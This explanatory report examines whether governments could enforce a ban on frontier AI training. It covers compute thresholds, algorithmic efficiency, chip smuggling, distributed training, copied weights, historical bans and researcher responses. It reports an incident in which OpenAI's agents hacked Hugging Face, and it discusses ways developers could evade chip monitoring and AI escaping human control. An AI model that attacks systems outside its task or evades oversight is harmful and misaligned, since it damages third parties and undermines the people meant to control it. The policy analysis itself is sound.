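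The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development. He guesses that making their work illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. A large drop is plausible for companies, since few investors would fund a crime and few firms could hide a large staff. But Scher's guess assumes a worldwide agreement, under which researchers could not simply move abroad.

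AI systems that do research would make the count less useful. Officials can interview a scientist or follow her to work. A model that can design experiments needs only chips to run, and its owner can copy it. Scher thinks AI may be doing much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. Police would then have to focus more on finding unregistered computers than on finding unemployed researchers.

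Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For example, a system that reads everything on researchers' work computers to find forbidden training methods could also find criticism of the president. Scher also includes polygraphs as a prompt for further investigation, but concedes that scientists have not established their reliability. Where courts are weak, a failed polygraph could be enough to send someone to prison.

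### What the police could do at home

Democracies and autocracies can both easily close a large, known data centre. A democracy needs a law and perhaps a court order before the power company disconnects the site, while an autocrat can just call the company. In June 2021, when China was banning bitcoin mining, officials in Sichuan province told electricity suppliers to cut off 26 suspected mines within days.

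China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining was much harder to enforce against small, scattered sites than against large ones. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell to almost nothing that summer, then recovered to about a fifth by September as miners went underground. Bitcoin miners can work in small groups with little communication between them. A frontier training run is much harder to split up, so a similar ban on AI would probably leave fewer developers operating, at least at the frontier.

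American law already makes big sites easier to investigate than small ones. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. In 2001 it ruled that police need a warrant to aim a heat sensor at a private home. To search inside either kind of building, officials would normally need a warrant, the owner's consent or a law that allows inspections. A licensing law could require regular audits of data centres, much as nuclear plants must accept inspectors, but it could not easily justify searching the homes of everyone who owns a powerful computer.

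To check what happens on private chips, a government might require monitoring software on them. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect this to meet resistance like Apple's in 2016, when the company fought in court an FBI demand for help getting into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to help in this way. Bernabei and colleagues recommend collecting only necessary information, such as whether a run has passed the threshold.

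An autocracy has fewer of these problems. Its police can search a laboratory without a warrant, freeze a company's bank account the same day, and recruit more informers than a democracy would tolerate. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. Watching a few thousand AI researchers would be a small operation by comparison. Informers would be especially useful for finding groups that use too little electricity to stand out in electricity records.

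Fear also distorts what the police learn. An informer may accuse a rival to get his job, and a local official may hide an illegal data centre because its owners pay him or because it brings in tax revenue. Democracies can instead reward people for accurate reports and protect them afterwards. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could persuade an engineer to report a secret training run while still working for the company doing it.

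An authoritarian ruler could close every private laboratory in the country and still not know whether the army had obeyed an order to stop its own AI work. An engineer in a democracy can take evidence of a secret military project to a legislator or a newspaper, at some risk, but in an autocracy the engineer would have to report a general to people who may work for that general.

### Countries that do not make chips

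A state without a chip industry has no advanced chip factories to shut and cannot stop TSMC from supplying everyone else. Even the United States depends heavily on production in Taiwan, though it can pressure manufacturers through export controls and its purchases.

A state that makes no advanced chips can still stop most large-scale training on its own territory, because data centres need its electricity and new chips have to pass through its customs. The United Arab Emirates, an autocracy that makes no advanced chips, hosts large data centres full of imported American ones, and its rulers could close them within hours. Smaller countries may have no large data centres to close. Ansari cites researchers who call countries without significant AI computing facilities the "Compute Desert", where governments have little prospect of influencing AI by controlling hardware.

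Closing local data centres would not stop residents from renting chips abroad over the internet. The government could block payments to foreign cloud companies and punish people it caught, but it would need help from those companies to see what residents were training.

The lack of a domestic chip industry is a bigger obstacle for a ruler who wants to take over AI than for one who wants to end it. A ban can succeed even if Nvidia never sells the country another chip. A ruler who seizes a data centre to use it will need spare parts and, within a few years, newer chips from foreign suppliers, who may be unwilling to sell to him after the seizure.

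## Which parts of AI development are hardest to stop?

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days and draws about 45 megawatts (MW), so police have a good chance of finding it. Their chances would be much worse if developers learned to use fewer chips, spread them over many buildings, or skipped training and copied an existing model. The table gives Barnett's ratings of how hard it would be for governments to reverse the main developments of this kind.

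| What goes wrong for the government | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|
| Operators deceive the equipment that monitors known chips | Yes |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| Chips reach owners whom nobody tracks | With difficulty |
| Training across many small sites becomes practical | With difficulty |
| Limits on research fail | With difficulty |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
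| Better methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

Published methods and copied files are harder to control than hardware, because officials can't make people forget a method or prove that nobody kept a copy of a file. They can replace a faulty monitor and, with enough effort, find a hidden chip. Barnett also warns that nobody knows how much is too much. A government might not learn that it had lost control until it tried to exercise that control.

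### Better methods need fewer chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. They call this algorithmic progress, though some of it comes from better training data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer can match a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations with only 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ. Published estimates of *r* run from about 3 to about 60, and the difference is enormous after three years:

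| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,200 for 90 days |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | About 32 for 90 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | One for two weeks |

The 1,200 chips would draw about 1.7 MW, far below the roughly 10 MW at which satellites reliably detect a data centre. Thirty-two chips fit in four servers.

The draft treaty that Barnett follows leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²² operations in 90 days, a two-thousandth of the operations in the original run. Progress would make the run possible on such a cluster after about seven years at the 3-fold annual rate, a little over three years at the 10-fold rate, and less than two years at the 60-fold rate.

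A government could respond by lowering its limit. At the 3-fold yearly rate, it would have to cut the limit from 10²⁶ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ within three years to keep banning the same capabilities, and would then have many more sites to inspect. If it left the limit alone, a company staying just below it could, after three years, legally train a model that would have taken almost 27 times as much compute when the ban began.

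By these sums, someone with 1,200 chips in three years' time could match one of today's frontier models, but might still be far behind whatever the largest laboratories abroad had built by then. Catching up to today's models would matter little to a ruler who mainly wanted to keep the domestic industry small, but a great deal to one who feared a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, because that ability would become cheaper to develop every year.

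### Why the estimates differ

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 measuring how well language models predicted the text in two standard collections. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, with halving times of 6 and 7.5 months.

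Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out the later training that rewards useful answers, where developers have recently made much of their progress.

The high figure includes those later rounds. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher scored models released between 2023 and 2025 by their average on ten widely used tests. For each of a series of score levels, he measured how fast the lowest training compute used to reach that level fell over time. The weighted average across the levels was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold.

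The estimate for each level used only a few models, and the results ranged from a 2-fold fall to a 30,000-fold fall, approximately. One reader thought this spread suggested that the method was unreliable. The reader also suspected that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 had inflated the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and still found an average fall of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection about those models.

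Other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models may look better than they are. Many newer models also work through a problem at length before answering, which moves part of the computation from training to inference. Scher himself doesn't fully trust the 60-fold figure. He expects a fall of about 20-fold over a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

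Ho has moved in the same direction. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, counting all stages of training, with a range of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Anyone planning a ban would probably do best to assume a figure near 10-fold. The 60-fold figure is still useful as a warning that chip controls could fail within a couple of years.

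### Would a ban slow the erosion?

All these estimates come from years when companies were spending freely on research and ever larger training runs, and a ban would stop both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the larger runs may explain most of the progress measured between 2017 and 2023. Its experiments compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the transformer in a run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ operations, the LSTM would need more than 20,000 times as much.

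Companies were increasing their training compute about fourfold each year in this period, so a single invention kept producing larger savings as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how researchers could mistake this for a steady flow of new inventions. If a ban kept training runs small, these growing savings would mostly stop. New ideas would also become harder to test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances which found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

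The main weakness is the extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ operations to 10²³, which is 100,000 times more. The experiments also left out better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for a large part of recent progress. He points out that models improved considerably in the year before he wrote, although training compute hardly grew.

Some of the savings in data also depend on large models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, using 3% of the training compute. Under a ban, developers could still distill existing models, but couldn't replace them with better ones.

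A fall in the number of researchers would slow progress further. Suppose a worldwide ban cut research effort to a tenth, the smallest drop in Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion. After three years, the original run would still need about 23,000 chips if the normal rate of progress was 3-fold a year, or about 9,400 if it was 60-fold. Both the worldwide ban and the proportional slowdown are assumptions. If only one country stopped, researchers elsewhere would keep publishing better methods, and a secret group in that country could use them with just one copy of each paper.

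### Many small sites and missing chips

A developer who still needs thousands of chips could avoid putting them in one place. In an ordinary training run, the chips share their adjustments to the weights after every step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so they exchange little enough data for long-distance links to carry. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion fragments of text, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,700 as many as the run in the example.

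*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Seven such sites could handle the run of 10²⁶ operations, and each would draw about 7 MW. The paper therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret data centres. The developer would still have to build, staff and supply seven sites, and an informer at any one of them could expose the rest. Sites of 16 chips would each be much harder to find, but the developer would need about 2,000 of them.

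At known data centres, officials could make this kind of training impractical by restricting connections to the outside. In one design, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text that users send and receive but not the much larger adjustments that training produces. Hidden sites would not have this restriction. Barnett suggests internet providers could look for suspicious traffic between them, though he expects competent groups to disguise it.

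Distributed training is more dangerous when a government cannot trace the chips. Smuggled chips are the worst case because they leave few of the sales records that police would follow. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls. Its central estimate of 140,000 is more than four times the number needed in the example.

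Once those smugglers got chips into China, American police couldn't reach the chips and the Chinese government had little reason to look for them. Developers in a country whose own government had banned large training runs would lack that protection, because they would need electricity and buildings within reach of the local police. Smuggling would therefore do more to move chips out of such a country than to keep training going inside it.

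A missing chip is also a less permanent problem than a published method, because nobody can copy the chip, it eventually breaks, and its owner needs another smuggler to replace it. Barnett thinks governments could recover chips from hidden facilities if they had enough political support, but that very wide ownership might be practically impossible to reverse. He recommends that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers now and steer those buyers towards renting from large data centres.

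### Copied weights

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s have a combined 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty could hold one of these models.

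A government would struggle to confirm that a model had been deleted. During training, developers spread copies of the weights across many chips and regularly save the unfinished model in case something fails. Even a company that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If only a few people outside the company had received a copy, police might still catch them before it spread, but they would have no realistic chance after thousands had downloaded it.

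How much the copying of model weights weakens a ban depends on what the ruler wants to stop. People with copied weights have the model's existing abilities and can adapt it fairly cheaply, but to build a much more capable successor they would still need a large training run or much better methods. A ban on new frontier models could therefore still work after old ones had been copied, but a ban on all AI use would fail, as would any ban imposed after somebody had trained a model too dangerous to leave in private hands.

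Even an old model that seems harmless may become more useful than its makers intended, because developers can improve some models' answers by letting them work on a problem for longer. This takes more compute but no new training. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if this made models dangerously capable. But very long runs would need many chips, so they would often happen at sites officials already watched.

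### AI that does AI research

A model that can do AI research combines several of these problems. Its owner can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train it, and use it to find methods that reduce the compute needed to train the next one. No single training run has to exceed the legal limit. Barnett therefore considers a model dangerous if it can automate research, even if it could do no direct harm.

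How far a secret group could get depends on whether each advance would speed up the next. Ho describes a measure of how much additional progress researchers get from additional effort. If it is above 1, progress accelerates because each improvement makes the AI researchers productive enough to find the next one sooner. If it is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the researchers' productivity. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

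The need for large experiments could also hold such a group back. If the benefits of the best new methods appear only in large training runs, a hidden cluster running clever AI researchers would produce many ideas but could not test the important ones. Ho considers this plausible but thinks automated researchers might find a way around it. A government is most likely to make a ban last if it acts before automated researchers exist, when the danger is hardest to demonstrate.

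### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's attempt to stop bitcoin mining in 2021 shows what can happen when a strong autocracy bans a use of computers. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines to compete at solving a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. Researchers at Cambridge University track where the machines are. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives their figures from before the ban, and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) gives those from just after it. The table's last two rows use data from Hashrate Index, an industry tracker, published in its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and in Philpot's update of the same survey (2026).

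| Date | China's share of the world's bitcoin mining power |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021, just after the ban | About 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% |

The fall to zero and the sudden recovery are both misleading. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gets its data from a few mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings. These pools represent only 32% to 38% of the world's mining power, and most of them were once based in China. They locate miners by internet address, which a miner can disguise by sending traffic through another country. In August 2021 the data showed Ireland and Germany with more than 4% each, although the researchers knew of hardly any mining there. They doubt that anyone could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining power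 in a month. More likely, many Chinese miners never stopped, hid their location during the first weeks of the ban, and then became less careful about hiding it.

The ban had a large effect at first. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that worldwide mining power fell by 38% in June 2021. Researchers can estimate this total without knowing where any machine is. The drop was close to China's share at the time, so most of its miners must have switched off, at least briefly. Many then moved their machines abroad. Reported American mining power rose by more than 60% between June and August, and by December the world total had almost returned to its level before the ban.

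Five years later, China was still the world's third-largest Bitcoin-mining country, even though enforcement in Xinjiang was shrinking its share. Its estimated mining power had grown almost fourfold since September 2021, from 30 to 115 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the mining puzzle). The two estimates come from different organisations, however.

Cryptocurrency miners can scatter small groups of machines wherever they find cheap electricity, including off the grid. A frontier developer can't easily scatter a training run that way, and earns nothing from the model until it is finished. People who run copied models, or adapt them on a few chips, are much more like the miners. Developers who train models from scratch would be too if better methods cut the number of chips they need from 32,000 to 32.

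### American controls on encryption

The American government's attempt to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad more closely resembles the problem of controlling copied weights. Until the end of 1996, the State Department classed encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but companies could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message protected by such a key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

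By then much stronger software was available abroad. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and foreigners soon had copies. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters exported the source code of a newer version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Foreign companies were also writing their own encryption software. A count at George Washington University in 1999 found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

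Daniel Bernstein sued over the controls in 1995, after the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student in California. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the ruling that autumn to rehear the case before more judges, so it never became a firm precedent. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the government gave up most of the controls. Companies could now export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. Another appeals court held that year that source code was speech.

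The lawsuit was only one reason for the retreat. American software companies complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign rivals while the controls failed to keep encryption from anyone determined to have it. A ruler who had silenced the courts and could ignore the companies would face less of this pressure. The controls also had some effect while they lasted. Many people abroad used the weak encryption that came with popular browsers because it was convenient. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many websites into using weak keys left over from the 1990s rules.

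One person could write an encryption program on a home computer, but nobody can train a frontier model on one, so the failure of the encryption controls is little evidence about whether a government could close large data centres. It does suggest that a government could not recall weights once they were public, although a terabyte of weights is harder to use than a small program that anyone could run at home. Bernstein's argument that code is speech might not protect weights, because he wrote his code to explain an idea to other people, whereas weights are numbers that a machine produced and nobody can read.

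### Leaks inside the state

A ban also depends on officials who may gain from breaking it. In August 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Between 2017 and 2021 he had supported a bitcoin mining company with subsidies and cheap electricity. Its roughly 160,000 machines used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and Xiao had officials falsify records to hide the mining. Most of this happened before the national ban on mining, but it shows that monitoring electricity use does little to expose a site when the official in charge of the readings is protecting it.

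Exemptions for the state leave a larger gap in a ban because they are legal. Venezuela's government reaffirmed a total ban on bitcoin mining in May 2026, yet the country's estimated mining power rose by about a fifth between March and June. An expert quoted by Philpot says the state runs most of the machines. It enforces the ban against private miners who strain the public grid but keeps mining with power that the grid cannot use.

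An army that kept its own AI laboratory would preserve much of what a ban was meant to end, including experienced researchers, a supply of new chips, and better methods that staff could pass on or sell. The police might have no right to enter the army's sites, and other ministries and favoured companies would have a reason to describe their own projects as military. Barnett warns that governments might also stockpile chips before a ban took effect so that they could continue without supervision.

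Dependence on AI would produce exemptions too. Once hospitals, banks and government offices rely on AI models, a ruler can't switch off every data centre without harming people whose support he needs. Investors who paid for new data centres expecting AI to keep improving would also lobby against a halt. Barnett's system would keep existing models running, but the data centres that serve them contain the same kinds of chips that developers use for training. A government that changed its mind could start training again without building anything, unless officials had restricted the connections between those chips.

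## What would researchers and companies do?

A clampdown depends on researchers and companies as well as officials. If a government made frontier development illegal, each researcher working on it would have four choices.

| Choice | What would attract a researcher | What would put a researcher off |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, by moving to permitted AI work or another field | Safety, a decent salary, staying near family | Lower pay, giving up work they believe in |
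| Leave the country | Legal work on frontier models, perhaps with old colleagues | Visas, exit bans, a shortage of chips in most countries |
| Work for the state | Chips, pay, protection from the police | Secrecy, military uses, fear of the ruler |
| Continue in secret | Belief in the work, curiosity, possible profit | Prison, informers, few chips, no recognition |

Under state capture, working for the state would probably be the most common choice, since the state would hold the chips. It might also be compulsory, as it was for Sergei Korolev, who spent much of the Second World War designing aircraft and rocket engines as a prisoner and later led the Soviet space programme. Nobody could do AI work for the state under a prohibition, because the state would have stopped too.

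How researchers respond to a clampdown may depend on what they expect AI to do. A researcher who expects it to cure cancer has a reason to carry on illegally, while one who expects it to escape human control may be relieved to stop.

Access to compute would limit researchers who kept working at home or emigrated. Rita Levi-Montalcini, whom Italy's racial laws of 1938 shut out of university work, studied chicken embryos in her bedroom in Turin with instruments she made from sewing needles, and later won a Nobel Prize. An AI researcher with a few chips could test small ideas at home or adapt an open-weight model, but could not train a frontier model there. Emigrants couldn't take a data centre with them, so their access to compute would depend on where they went. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it knew of, and China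 about 15%. A researcher who moved from China to California would gain access to more chips, while one who moved from California to China or Europe would probably have fewer.

### When scientists left Nazi Germany

The Nazi dismissals are the best-studied case of a government driving out its own scientists. More than 1,000 scientists were dismissed between 1933 and 1940, according to Clarivate, a company that sells data on scientific publications. Most were Jewish, and the government considered others politically unreliable. Some university departments lost several people and others lost nobody, for reasons that had little to do with how good their future research was likely to be. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences between departments to measure the effects of the losses.

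Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* uses records of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at a German university from 1925 to 1938 to compare scientists who stayed in depleted departments with those whose departments were intact. Losing colleagues in the same department, even outstanding ones, had no detectable effect on what the remaining scientists produced. An earlier version of the paper found that professors did suffer when they lost good co-authors, and that doctoral students suffered when their department lost good professors. In a later study of mathematics students, those whose department's professors were one standard deviation better were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their thesis in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors.

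Waldinger also compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but the damage from the dismissals lasted for decades. This suggests that a ruler who wants to capture AI would harm the next generation as well as the present one by driving out researchers. The comparison with buildings probably doesn't apply to frontier AI, which depends on equipment far more than most science did in the 1930s.

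The countries that took the refugees in gained from them. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, studied chemists because they usually patent their inventions, whereas much research in physics was classified. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% more in the fields where the émigrés had worked than in the fields of other German chemists. Émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing in the United States, but the increase remained substantial when the economists predicted the affected fields from what the dismissed chemists had worked on before 1933.

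Using records of more than 500,000 American inventors, Moser and her co-authors traced the rise to newcomers whom the émigrés attracted into their fields. Inventors already in those fields did not become more productive. Patenting was still elevated in the 1950s, according to NBER's summary of the study, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). Moser and her colleagues counted about 2,400 academics among roughly 133,000 German Jewish émigrés up to 1944. A small number of emigrants can therefore have a large effect abroad if they train others. But the chemists joined a country with plenty of laboratories, while an AI researcher's new country may have many keen students but not enough chips for them.

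*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that academics dismissed in Nazi Germany were more likely to emigrate if they had more ties to people who had left in 1933 or 1934. Professional contacts helped more than contacts in the wider Jewish community. AI researchers change employers often and tend to know people at several laboratories. The first departures could therefore quickly lead to others, and a ruler who wanted to keep researchers would have to close the border early.

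### Where AI researchers train and work

The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and only 28% in China. Of those at American institutions, 38% had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the United States. The figures are four years old and are based on published work, so they may miss many people at companies that publish little.

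Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. But China increasingly trains its own researchers. A study at Stanford's Hoover Institution of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

An American clampdown would therefore affect many foreign nationals, who already have some reason to feel insecure after the June export order cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from two models. American citizens could leave too, since a democracy can't easily forbid that. But if the government put training methods under export control, an American could be prosecuted for explaining one to a foreign employer.

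China has begun to restrict AI workers' travel directly. Leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before going abroad, according to a May 2026 Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed approval, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). An executive whose family stays behind has a strong reason to return from a business trip.

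Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the limits cover. But the government clearly has legal powers to keep people in the country. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes rules, in force since 15 September, that allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to "industrial or technological security".

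These limits could backfire. The Bloomberg reporters suggest that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop. Companies may also find it harder to recruit people who would lose their freedom to travel by accepting a promotion.

### He Jiankui and the evidence on complying

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received shorter sentences. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

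Nobody appears to have produced another gene-edited baby since the He Jiankui case, apart from a third child from his own experiment. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos and implant them, but there is no sign that he did. Scientists in several countries kept editing embryos in the laboratory without implanting them, which remained legal in many places. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and opened a new laboratory to work on gene therapy. Interest in implanting edited embryos has also revived, and in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

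So a narrow ban can hold for years, even in a field whose basic tools are cheap and widely available. The prison sentence wasn't the only reason scientists complied. Most in the field already thought the experiment was wrong and had never intended to repeat it. They also gave up very little by complying, since they could keep their laboratories, their students and almost all of their research.

Something similar could be true of AI if a government banned only the largest training runs. Most people who work on AI could still have a legal career improving small models or building products with existing ones, and many would probably settle for that. If the government banned the whole field, they would have much less to lose by leaving the country or breaking the law. Large AI models also have a huge number of paying customers, which edited babies did not have in 2018.

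### Would shame do the work of the police?

Some people who favour a ban on human-level AI argue that it would slow research even if determined people could evade it. Researchers want to publish their ideas, attract students and tell their friends what they do all day, and they could do none of this in a secret laboratory. They would also lose the sense, which most of them want, that they are doing something good, or at least harmless, by the standards of the people around them.

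The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further in 2023 and argued that moral stigma could do this without police. He expected lost jobs, AI pornography and violent uses of AI to disgust the public, and that disgust to spread to everyone connected with the technology. Investors would sell their shares, suppliers and banks would refuse AI companies as customers, and researchers' families would be ashamed of them. Miller thought researchers were especially vulnerable because they are used to admiration and can easily find well-paid work in fields such as cybersecurity or games. Laws might follow, and neighbours and relatives would report violations, so a government wouldn't need to monitor all computer research.

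Today's laboratories are a reasonable test of both arguments. Frontier companies publish little about how they train their best models. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a 2024 letter in which current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Thousands of researchers work at these companies anyway, so the wish to publish is evidently not strong enough to keep people out of secretive work. But staff at OpenAI can still say where they work, and hundreds of millions of people use what they make, while an illegal laboratory could offer neither kind of recognition.

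Researchers' pay is a bigger problem for Miller. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. If AI work is stigmatized but still legal, companies can pay people to put up with the stigma, as tobacco companies do. A ban would make it much harder to raise the money for this, because an illegal project can't openly sell its model or list its shares.

Public opinion hasn't yet produced anything close to what Miller expected. Most Americans in one poll called AI bad for society, but people who find a chatbot useful at work are unlikely to shun its makers. AI also has many uses, and disgust at one need not spread to the others. Even if Americans came to feel disgust at AI as a whole, researchers could move to a country that admired them. Miller recognised that his argument requires disapproval in both America and China, but the Chinese government is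 promoting AI.

### Researchers who want the option to slow down

Many AI researchers have asked for the means to impose restraint, although the sceptical argument assumes they would resist it. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

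The list grew quickly. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list, counts 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, gives an early count by company:

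| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include people who do no research, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. But most employees did not sign, and there is no way to tell how many of them disagreed and how many never got round to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which made signing safer and makes the signatures weaker evidence of courage. Even so, almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names.

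Signatories disagreed about how far to go. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. A third, Jason Wolfe, wanted democratic processes to decide the pace.

Amodei went beyond the statement in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

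1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step may need government waivers from antitrust law, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can look like a cartel. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports that Sam Altman agreed the industry should pace itself and promised to match the first step, and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

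Amodei's plan is still vague about how much slower companies should go. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* notes that the plan has no timetable, compute limit or common measure. He also runs Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and a pact among the leading companies could protect their lead. But a slowdown that applied to Anthropic would cost it money too.

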